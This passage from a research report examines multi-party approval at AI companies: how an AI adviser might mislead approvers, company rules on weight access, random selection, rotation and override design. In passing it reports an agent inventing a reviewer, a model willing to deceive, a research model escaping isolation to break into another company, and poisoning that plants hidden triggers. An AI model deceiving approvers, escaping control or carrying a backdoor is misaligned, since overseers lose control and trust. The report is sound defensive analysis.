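An AI system would also have to try to persuade the approvers, for its own ends or because someone told it to. Levy and colleagues expect today's leading models to do this very rarely by default. However, they mention the agent that invented a reviewer during the AI Security Institute's tests, and a later evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra was similarly willing to deceive.

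Trained approvers seem likely to resist an AI that openly urges them to do something plainly dangerous. The evidence gives much less reason to be confident in them when a trusted assistant supplies an incomplete analysis and the request looks routine.

### Experiments that would settle it

Levy and colleagues outline a more relevant experiment, in which participants would face a decision too hard to make unaided, for example because the evidence fills more documents than they have time to read. Some would get an AI adviser that argued for the right answer, and others would get one that argued for the wrong answer. The researchers would compare the two groups' decisions and ask participants how suspicious they were of the adviser. To test the effect of trust, the researchers could have the adviser give good advice on several tasks before it gave any bad advice, or they could run the study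 for months.

This would measure how often one person is persuaded, but the security of multi-party authorization depends on how often several people are persuaded to approve the same request. A further experiment could pair participants and give both partners the same misleading adviser. In other pairs, the partners would use different models, or one partner would have only the original documents. The main result would be the share of pairs in which both people approved the harmful request.

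Such a study could use about 180 pairs in each condition. Suppose each person wrongly consents 20% of the time. If the partners' mistakes are independent, both will consent in 4% of pairs. If sharing an adviser produces a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, both will consent in 12%. With that sample, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Finding suitable participants would be harder. Students and online volunteers could show whether a shared adviser makes people fail together, but not how often experienced approvers would fail. Levy and colleagues note that staff at leading AI companies are in high demand. Secretly manipulating them in a long experiment would also raise ethical problems. A company could instead ask its approvers to consent in advance to occasional tests, then add harmless dummy requests, accompanied by misleading AI analyses, to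 their ordinary work and explain each one afterward. If pairs who shared an adviser rarely approved the same bad request, even after months of good advice, there would be much less reason to worry that a single system could sway many approvers.

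## What do AI companies require before one employee can act?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules meant to stop an employee from acting alone to access a trained model's files. They also describe reviews for changing a model's safeguards, widening its access or releasing it, but mostly don't specify how many people must agree. Their chief executives may not need anyone's consent for the biggest decisions. The people who give these approvals also work every day with some of the most capable AI systems, often before the public can use them.

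### Four acts that need protecting

Copying a model's weights is the hardest act to undo. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Changing the safeguards can do as much harm and be harder to notice. An employee might weaken the filters that block requests about weapons, or tamper with a model's training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that someone could train a model to secretly serve an attacker's interests, although they think current models can't do this in a sophisticated way. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. An insider who can add documents to the training data doesn't need access to the weights, so a rule that requires a second person only for access to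 the weights would not apply.

Expanding a model's access lets it do more, for example by connecting it to the internet or the company's own code. Releasing a model makes it available to customers. The company can withdraw it later, but can't reverse harm that users have already done with it.

### Anthropic's second person for the weights

Anthropic introduced two-party control in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. According to its report on these protections, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically.

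Requiring approval for access makes it harder for an outsider to get the model weights with one stolen account. It protects less against a manipulated employee, who can give a sincere and plausible reason for needing them. The approver then has to judge whether the work requires the weights, and the published description doesn't explain how to make that judgment.

ASL-3 also excludes risk from the insiders best placed to misuse the system, whom Anthropic calls "sophisticated." Anthropic uses the term for anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. It calls insiders without access to these systems "basic."

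Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3. The second approval still hinders these insiders, and in *Activating ASL3 protections* Anthropic promises further work on sophisticated insiders, but it does not claim that ASL-3 adequately defends against them.

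Critics disagree with Anthropic about whether it meets even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it probably doesn't. Part of the dispute is about who counts as an insider. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic describes many of its controls only in general terms.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With a hypothetical model of 2 terabytes and a hypothetical limit of 20 gigabytes a day, copying the weights out would take 100 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary. A limit like this works even if every approver has been deceived, provided that they can't raise it.

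Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found for this report, took effect in July. In it, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but notes that the specifics may change, so it could replace two-party control with something it considered equally good.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI gives less detail about weights. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists "multi-party approval" as one example of its access controls, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. The framework does not specify how many people must approve or who they are. OpenAI also screens and trains its staff and monitors for unusual activity.

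Google DeepMind's equivalent is its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It is one of twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Version 3.0 of the framework, from 2025, matches dangerous capabilities to recommended levels of security and leaves decisions to the company's own governance bodies. Outsiders can't tell from a security level whether two people must approve access to the model's weights. Google has published an account of multi-party authorization on its production systems, but it is about engineering in general.

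### Which attackers each security level is for

Google DeepMind's levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report defines each of its five levels by the strongest attacker that level should stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
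| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

RAND's SL3 is not equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3. SL3 is meant to protect against insiders, while ASL-3 does not cover insiders who have access to the model weights.

The draft SL5 standard, dated March 2026 and posted publicly that May, attempts to turn the top level into detailed requirements. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this does not commit either company to the standard.

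The draft's dual authorization rule requires two people to approve an operation on weights, and at least one must be a "custodian", someone at the highest of five sensitivity levels. Software could enforce this with an approval workflow or a split cryptographic key. At least two authorized people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure areas, and only custodians may enter without an escort.

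Custodians fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. The company interviews them and their references, repeats the screening every 13 months and monitors their work closely. Thiergart and colleagues recommend dual authorization partly because they doubt that private vetting can expose a well-trained spy. They suggest that companies may need the government's help.

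The draft also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites, so that one hidden flaw doesn't defeat both. The dual authorization rule doesn't require similar independence between the two people, except that one must be a custodian. Both could work on the same team and have heard the same argument.

### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

Much of the risk from a model begins before its release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (April 2025) wrote that there appeared to be no governance of AI systems inside the companies that build them. OpenAI has since published much more about its own process, including *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

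According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an OpenAI model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

OpenAI keeps models off the internet during research. Once staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The review before internal deployment may therefore matter more than the review before release, because a harmful model could interfere with the systems OpenAI uses to build and check later models.

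The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. This is a review by several people, but the published account doesn't give a minimum number of approvals the model needs to move on.

OpenAI added these controls after a research model escaped its isolation in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A smaller failure in September shows how much the response to an alert depends on people. Monitoring software detected within 15 minutes that an agent had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

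A company can safely let one person order a job stopped. A mistaken stop wastes time and money, but the company can restart the job. Requiring a second person's approval would give an attacker or a misguided colleague a chance to delay the shutdown.

AI already helps with some of these checks. When OpenAI employees use its coding tool, the company requires by default that software assess potentially dangerous actions and send them back to the user. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help review routine code changes, mostly in less sensitive files, and requires additional reviews for some changes to code that handles model weights and security.

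OpenAI's governance framework covers the risk of "harmful manipulation", but its examples are influence operations and election interference, not a model persuading OpenAI's own reviewers. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

### Required, promised and checked

Few of these rules are legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights, including from their own staff. But the law lets each company choose its method and does not require two approvers.

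| Rule | Status | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: second person approves access to weights | In use since 2025, under a voluntary policy | Auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements |
| OpenAI: multi-party approval for weights | An example in a framework written to meet legal duties | General security audits and certification |
| OpenAI: safety reviews before staff use and release | Company policy | Outside groups are assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
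| Anthropic: controls on insiders up to the chief executive | A recommendation for the whole industry | No commitment to check |
| SL5: two people, including a custodian | A draft standard | No commitment to check |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes arrangements for four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work on site and talk to employees. They can learn more this way than from a document, but they mainly study models and monitoring rather than whether a second approver reads a request.

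A security audit can confirm that the software requires two approvals, but two names in a log don't show that both people thought about the request, as the hospital double-checks showed. The companies could publish how many requests for model weights they receive, how many the second person refuses, and how many planted bad requests that person catches. Anthropic's ASL-3 report and OpenAI's framework don't include these figures.

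### When the chief executive decides

A computer can withhold the weights until it has two valid approvals, whatever the employee's rank. It can't block a decision to accept more risk in the same way, because people make that decision using their authority, and they may also have the authority to rewrite the approval rule.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may approve or reject the recommendation. The group can make a careless decision embarrassing, but it cannot veto one. A board committee provides oversight.

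Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest that helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers, which stops executives from choosing a friendly one on their own. This approval covers the choice of reviewer, not the decision to release a model.

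In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends stronger limits for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It argues that developers should then be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls or monitoring for everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". TheZvi welcomed an earlier version of this recommendation in an outside commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

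*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expects. However, the controls on the chief executive are among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Its own plans include logging all critical development work and using AI to look for worrying behavior by staff and AI systems. These measures might expose a chief executive's misuse of a model, but they are weaker than requiring another person's consent before the chief executive can act.

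Later that month Anthropic showed that executive discretion can also favor caution. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay was for six weeks and that chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Without a binding rule, a chief executive who can extend a delay can probably also end it early.

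Companies can change their safety policies too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, and began rewriting its safety framework. Under its separate governance framework, OpenAI must present important changes to board committees or directors and publish them within 30 days. Outsiders can object once a change is published, but it may already be in force.

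A board can dismiss a chief executive, but this powerful check is hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within five days. Most of the directors then lost their seats. A director considering a veto today would remember that outcome, even though the dispute was not about approving a particular model.

### Should someone outside the company have to agree?

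Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a team to enforce them. They also propose that companies tell government agencies about a system's abilities and safeguards before staff start using it. The agencies would then be a second group with a duty to ask questions, though receiving this information wouldn't in itself give them the right to refuse deployment.

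The companies support some outside involvement. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers need to make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. Both positions concern future industry rules, so neither gives an outsider a veto today.

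Unlike an employee, an outside approver can't be dismissed by the chief executive and doesn't lose money or a promotion if a release is late. They may also notice an assumption that everyone inside the company has stopped questioning. Drug companies already need a regulator's consent before they sell a new medicine, even when their own scientists are confident in it.

Critics can reasonably object that few outsiders understand the newest models, and that those who do may have worked for the companies or hope to. Giving outsiders access to secrets also gives spies another way to steal them. Slow approval could delay a new version that fixes a dangerous fault. Anthropic adds that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful may set the pace of development. This is an argument against binding only one company, and Anthropic uses it to support rules for all of them.

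A narrower requirement would avoid some of these drawbacks. It could require a company to get outside consent before releasing a much more capable model or giving it wide access to the company's own systems, but leave the company free to pause, withdraw a model or repair a safeguard without consent. Someone would still have to decide which models count as much more capable and how quickly the outsider must answer.

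The outside approver also needs evidence undistorted by the company's AI. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and says developers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence. If a company's executives and an outside regulator rely on the same manipulated test results, both may approve the release in good faith.

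## How should approvers be chosen so that one campaign cannot reach them all?

An institution can draw its approvers at random from a large group after someone makes a request, so that an attacker doesn't know whom to persuade. This works well against a campaign that has reached only a few people. If the campaign has reached much of the institution, the approvers also need to differ in what they know and how they check requests.

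### The arithmetic of a random draw

Suppose a company has 100 people who can approve a dangerous action, and any two of them must agree. An attacker has persuaded five. A requester who picks the approvers only has to find two of those five. If software draws the pair at random, the chance of getting two persuaded people is

(5/100) × (4/99) ≈ 0.2%.

Unlimited retries undo much of this. If the requester can withdraw after each refusal and ask for a new pair, 100 draws raise the chance to about 18%. But nearly every failed draw shows the request to someone the attacker hasn't persuaded, so a company that records refusals should notice the pattern early.

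If a campaign has persuaded 40 of the 100 approvers, a randomly chosen pair has a 16% chance of both being persuaded. Over ten draws, the chance of getting at least one such pair rises to 82%. If five randomly chosen approvers must all agree, the chance that all five have been persuaded is only 0.9% on a single draw.

These figures assume that persuaded people always approve, everyone else always refuses, and nobody can influence the draw. They also assume that the attacker can't reach the approvers once the software has drawn their names. If he can talk to both, and persuades 30% of the people he talks to, he will succeed with a random pair 9% of the time, the same as with a fixed pair. An AI system that has already talked to all 100 people has the same odds. Random selection stops the attacker from choosing the approvers who are easiest to persuade, but it doesn't make any of them harder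 to persuade.

A random draw may also pick someone who doesn't understand the request. Scientific conferences face a similar problem, since they need reviewers with the right expertise, but some reviewers have made deals with authors to get their papers and praise them. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that limits any reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper. On data from a 2018 conference, a limit of 50% still gave 90.8% of the best possible match between reviewers' expertise and papers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) puts the usual loss at 5% to 15% of match quality.

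A 50% chance would be far too high for an irreversible act, and a lower limit would reduce the approvers' expertise further. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* also describes how reviewers can raise their chances of being assigned a paper by editing their public list of publications. A company that favors relevant experts in its draw should therefore judge expertise from records that the experts can't edit.

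### Venice and the boy who drew the lots

From 1268 to 1797, the Venetian Republic chose its head of state, the doge, in ten rounds that alternated between lotteries and elections. A lottery picked 30 members of the Great Council and a second lottery reduced them to 9. Those 9 elected 40 people, a lottery reduced the 40 to 12, and the process continued until a group of 41 elected the doge. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) note in *Electing the Doge of Venice* that no two members of a family could serve in the same group. The Venetians also sequestered the voters, according to Molinari (2020) in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*.

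The lotteries kept anyone from knowing in advance which 41 people to bribe. In Mowbray and Gollmann's model, a candidate who had bribed 30% of a large electorate would win about 19% of the time if everyone else opposed him, and he would need to bribe about 77% for a 90% chance. In a simple majority vote, he would be certain to lose with 30% and certain to win with just over half. The lotteries therefore made victory much harder to guarantee but gave small conspiracies a chance. Venice had to elect someone, but a company can refuse a request, so it can avoid this drawback by requiring every approver it draws to agree.

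The weak point was the person who drew the lots. From 1328, this was the first boy a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and arranged for the official to see him first. They suggest combining random numbers from several sources, since the result is random if any one source is. For example, three organizations could each submit a number in a sealed envelope, open the envelopes together and add the numbers. None of them could control the total without knowing the other two numbers in advance.

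### Cheating around a fair draw

Customs software in Madagascar's main port is supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) found that 10% of declarations were not assigned at random, and that certain inspectors kept getting declarations from the same customs brokers. These declarations had a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. Chalendard and colleagues didn't observe bribes, but they think brokers were paying computer staff or the port manager to get the inspectors they wanted.

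Customs then handed the draw to an outside organization, which almost eliminated the suspicious pairings. Within months, computer staff got around this by withholding 7.2% of declarations from the outside organization, and the old pairings reappeared among those. A company that uses an outside body to draw approvers should also have someone check the actions carried out against the list of draws, because an action missing from that list never went to a random panel.

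Other people get around random assignment by retrying. The federal court in northern Illinois assigns judges at random. Some companies sue dozens or hundreds of online sellers there in a single case, which only some judges allow. Fackrell, in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, describes companies that respond to a skeptical judge by dropping all but one seller and filing a new case against the rest. Some repeat this until they get a judge they like. In January 2026 one judge called the practice a "willful abuse" of the judicial process and permanently dismissed such a case. *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, doubts that such a mild penalty will deter anyone.

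To stop someone from taking a refused request to new approvers, a company can send any later request with the same effect back to the approvers who refused the first one, even if a different employee submits it in different words or splits it into parts.

### Juries and the power to block

Courts also draw jurors at random, and sometimes sequester them to guard against bribes and threats. England required all twelve jurors to agree until 1967, when Parliament allowed verdicts agreed by ten. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, argued that criminals were bribing or frightening jurors, and under the old rule a single corrupt juror could prevent a conviction.

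Suppose criminals have corrupted 10% of potential jurors. A random jury of twelve will include at least one corrupt juror, enough to block a unanimous verdict, 72% of the time. It will include the three needed to block a ten-vote verdict only 11% of the time. Requiring ten votes instead of twelve is therefore a strong defense against blocking if corruption is common.

There was little evidence that jury bribery was common. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1967), an opponent noted that Jenkins had cited six cases known to the London police over three years. APPEAL, a British charity that works on wrongful convictions, later found little evidence of widespread bribery, as well as documents suggesting that the change to majority verdicts was partly meant to reduce the influence of immigrant and working-class jurors.

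Majority verdicts also let a court convict someone despite two jurors' sincere doubts. One member of Parliament recalled the Peasenhall murder case, in which the first jury reportedly split 11 to 1 for conviction and a second jury, less than four months later, split 11 to 1 for acquittal. If two juries can disagree this much, a requester whose first panel refused has much to gain from a second panel.

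When an act is irreversible but can wait, wrongly approving it is usually worse than wrongly refusing it, so it makes sense to require every approver to agree. Jenkins's argument is stronger where refusing is also dangerous.

### Rotation breaks up partnerships

Many frauds depend on two people learning to trust each other, and rotation gives them less time to do so. Klaus Abbink tested this in a bribery experiment (*Staff Rotation*, 1999; published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*). In each of 30 rounds, a "firm" could offer an "official" a bribe. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that helped the firm, cost the official a little and harmed the 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

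When the software re-matched firms and officials each round, the average bribe was 44% lower than with fixed pairs, and the share of rounds with a harmful decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who received a bribe were also less likely to do what the firm wanted, presumably because they couldn't expect another from the same firm.

Later experiments had broadly similar results. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned the favor less often when matched with strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favors. Rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. In Schikora's experiment, adding a second official increased corruption, but the groups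 stayed together for all ten rounds, so rotation might have helped there too.

Abbink's experiment didn't include the cost of training people for new jobs or the expertise they lose by moving. Rules on company auditing involve the same trade-off. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, while the United States requires only a change of lead partner after five years. Auditors may be more honest if they know a successor will read their files, but a new firm has to learn the business and may miss things an experienced one would catch.

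Rotating approvers can help an attacker who relies on persuasion rather than a long relationship. Suppose he persuades 30% of the people he talks to. If the same two approvers serve all year and don't change their minds, he has a 9% chance of persuading both. If a new pair takes over each month and he can resubmit his request to each pair, his chance over the year is 68%. An institution that rotates its approvers should therefore make earlier refusals binding on the new ones.

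### Renewing shares of a key

Shares of a cryptographic key can be rotated, much as approvers can. In Shamir's method, described earlier, several people hold shares of a secret and a quorum can rebuild it. If the shares never change, an attacker can steal them one at a time over several years until he has enough. Proactive secret sharing, which Amir Herzberg and colleagues described in 1995, regularly replaces the shares without changing the secret.

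Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people can rebuild it. Their shares are 10, 13 and 16, the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 of a straight line that starts at the secret, 7, and rises by 3 per position. To renew the shares, the holders add a second line that starts at zero. If that line rises by 4 per position, they add 4, 8 and 12. Their new shares are 14, 21 and 28, which lie on a new line that still starts at 7.

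A thief who stole the first person's old share, 10, and the second person's new share, 21, would draw a line through them and get –1. He would need two shares from the same period to find the secret. In a real system, each holder contributes part of the random line so that nobody knows all of it, and all the holders must destroy their old shares.

Renewing shares helps against a thief who breaks into one computer at a time, but not against someone who persuades a share holder, because the holder receives a new share and remains persuaded. A company worried about persuasion would also have to replace some of the holders.

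### Differences that matter

A campaign often spreads through a team or profession, so an institution can be much safer if it draws approvers from different groups. Suppose the 100 eligible people work in five departments of 20, and an attacker has persuaded 40 of them. The table shows the chance that every approver drawn is among those 40.

| How approvers are drawn | The 40 fill two departments | The 40 are spread evenly |
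|---|---|---|
| Any two people | 16% | 16% |
| Two people from different departments | 10% | 16% |
| Any five people | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One person from each department | 0% | 1.0% |

Drawing at most one approver from each department helps greatly when the persuaded people work together and does almost no harm when they don't. Jecmen and colleagues found that software can efficiently keep peer reviewers from the same institution off the same paper while still matching expertise well. Finding the best assignment for an arbitrary list of suspicious pairs is much harder, so a company should probably use simple groups such as departments.

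Choosing approvers from different departments is only a rough way to keep one campaign from reaching them all. Approvers with different employers don't all fear the same boss, and those from different professions know different facts. If a release would earn three of them a bonus, all three have a reason to accept a weak argument for it. Approvers who rely on the same briefing can share its mistakes even if they have nothing else in common. Approvers who use different AI advisers can also share mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same errors. At least one approver should therefore work from the original documents without an AI assistant.

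Choosing approvers of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds may not make them less likely to make the same mistakes. Two engineers who grew up on different continents may still have taken the same training course, read the same test results and asked the same chatbot about them. Demographic variety has other good reasons behind it, such as fairness, and it can help prevent shared mistakes when it brings in people who have different experience of the matter or hear from different sources.

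A company can measure how often two approvers make the same mistakes by planting bad requests. Suppose two approvers separately review the same 200 planted requests, and each approves 20. If their mistakes were independent, they would both approve about 2 of the same requests. If they both approve 10 of the same requests, their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.44, and together they miss 5% of bad requests instead of 1%. The company could compare pairs from the same team with pairs from different teams, or pairs who use the same AI adviser with pairs who use different ones.

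It is harder to measure how often approvers make the same mistakes when they make few of them. If each approves only 1 bad request in 100, a test with 200 bad requests will produce about two mistakes each, too few to show how often they coincide. The company would need thousands of test requests or much harder ones. Harder requests are probably more useful, but they should cover several kinds of deception, because two approvers may catch different forged invoices and still fall for the same appeal to conscience.

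### Adding an AI approver

An AI system could also review each request. It can read thousands of pages without getting tired, and the company can test it far more often than it could test a person. It may notice that a changed file is missing from the summary, which a busy human could easily overlook.

The company should add an AI reviewer to the human approvers rather than replace one of them with it. Suppose two people together let through 1 harmful request in 500. If the AI catches 80% of those, the rate falls to 1 in 2,500. If it sees the same misleading evidence as the humans and catches only 10%, the rate is about 1 in 556, still slightly better than before. But if the AI replaces one of the humans, an attacker who fools it has only one person left to persuade.

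An AI reviewer may be easier to fool than a person, because an attacker with access to the same model can try thousands of messages in private. Thiergart and colleagues warn in their draft security standard that outside data may contain inputs designed to compromise AI systems that review code. An AI reviewer also shouldn't judge requests to expand its own access or release its own weights, for the same reason that a person shouldn't judge requests to expand their own access.

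People may check less carefully if they know that an AI is checking too. The company can reduce this by having each person record a judgment before seeing the AI's comments. If the AI objects, its reasons should go to the human approvers, who would have to answer them in writing before going ahead. If the AI had an absolute veto, its mistakes would block legitimate requests, and staff would soon look for ways around it.

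### Emergencies, real and invented

The draft standard repeats NIST's warning about waiting for a second approval in an emergency. But its guidance on dual authorization doesn't describe an override, so each company would have to design its own.

An emergency override that needs only one signature can undo all the protection described so far. If an attacker has persuaded 5 of 100 eligible people and any of them can declare an emergency, he doesn't need the random draw to select them. He can also persuade an honest person by creating urgency, for example by causing a small outage and then phoning the on-call engineer to say only an immediate change will stop it from spreading.

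The best safeguard is to limit what an override can do. One person might be allowed to disconnect a server, revoke a password or stop a program, because the company can reverse these actions. The same person shouldn't be allowed to copy a secret file or delete the last backup. The permission should expire within an hour or so. The system should alert several people outside the requester's team, using software the requester can't switch off.

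People who weren't involved should review each override the next day and ask whether the emergency was real, who first called it urgent, and what would have happened if the engineer had waited for a second person. They should also count the overrides, because a team that uses one every week either has a badly designed approval process or has stopped taking it seriously. Review can't undo an irreversible act, so such acts should have no override unless waiting could cause equally permanent harm.

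### When refusing is dangerous

An approver who has been bribed or misled can do great damage by saying no, for example when a software company needs to release a repair for a flaw that criminals are already using. Jecmen and colleagues describe "torpedo reviewing", in which a few hostile reviewers try to get assigned to papers they dislike in order to block them. They quote a warning that two or three people could end a whole line of research this way.

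For actions like the software repair, a company can require approval from three of five approvers instead of all five, so that one or two people can't block the action. It can also set a deadline and call on a reserve approver if someone doesn't answer. Treating silence as consent would be a mistake, because an attacker could then get approval by keeping the approvers busy or cutting off their phones.

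In the hardest cases, either choice can cause permanent harm. Opening a dam's gates may flood a village, and keeping them shut may break the dam. No voting rule removes that danger, but the people in charge can agree in calm conditions on the water level at which the gates should open. During a storm, the approvers only have to confirm that the water has reached that level, using two gauges that work in different ways. An attacker would have to falsify both gauges, which is probably harder than persuading two frightened people that this storm is an exception.

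### A design for publishing a model's weights

Suppose an AI company wants to publish the weights of an advanced model. It cannot get the weights back once others have copied them, but delaying publication by a month would do little harm. The company therefore requires five approvers to agree and allows no emergency override.

Approvers come from five lists of 20 eligible people each: security staff, safety researchers, engineers, lawyers, and outside experts from several employers. Nobody who worked on the model or would earn money from its release can serve. The chief executive can make a request but can't approve it or choose who will. All approvers receive the same pay whether they say yes or no.

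Once the requester submits the request, software locks its contents. The company, an outside auditor and a university each submit a sealed random number, and the sum of these numbers selects one approver from each list, plus a reserve. The reserve steps in only if the first person is ill or reports a conflict of interest before seeing the request. The requester doesn't learn who the approvers are until after the vote. The approvers have three days, work separately, and must report anyone who contacts them about the decision.

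All five see a plain description of which files the system will publish and where, generated by software that the requester can't alter. They also get the original test results, the arguments against release and any earlier refusals. Three of them must check something for themselves:

- The security officer confirms that the files match the description.
- The safety researcher repeats some of the tests for dangerous abilities on a computer that the model's developers don't control.
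- The outside expert interviews a critic of the release, whom the requester did not choose.

The engineer and the lawyer examine the written case. One of them uses an AI assistant and the other doesn't.

These separate checks matter more than the number of approvers. Suppose a misleading argument persuades 90% of people who only read it but 10% of those who check something for themselves, and that it affects each person independently. Five readers would all approve 59% of the time, while two readers and three checkers would all approve 0.08% of the time.

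All five approvers vote at the same time, without discussing the request first. If they all approve, the company waits 14 days before publishing, and anyone on the five lists can stop the release by reporting a new fact. Five other people hold shares of the key that unlocks the weights, and they renew those shares every month. Any three of these keyholders can unlock the weights, but only after checking the five recorded votes.

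If any approver refuses, the weights stay locked. The company tells the requester the reasons but not who gave them, and sends the full record to the outside auditor. The requester can appeal once, after 30 days, if it has new evidence or has changed the model. A new panel then hears the case and sees why the first one refused. A second refusal is final for that version of the model, no matter who asks next.

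Allowing a single appeal lets more sound releases through but gives an attacker a second chance. If each approver passes a sound release 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, one panel approves 77% of sound releases and the appeal raises this to 95%. If an attacker has persuaded 40 of the 100 eligible people, spread evenly across the lists, the appeal raises the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. A company that finds 2% too high could abolish the appeal, but it would then wrongly block nearly a quarter of its sound releases.
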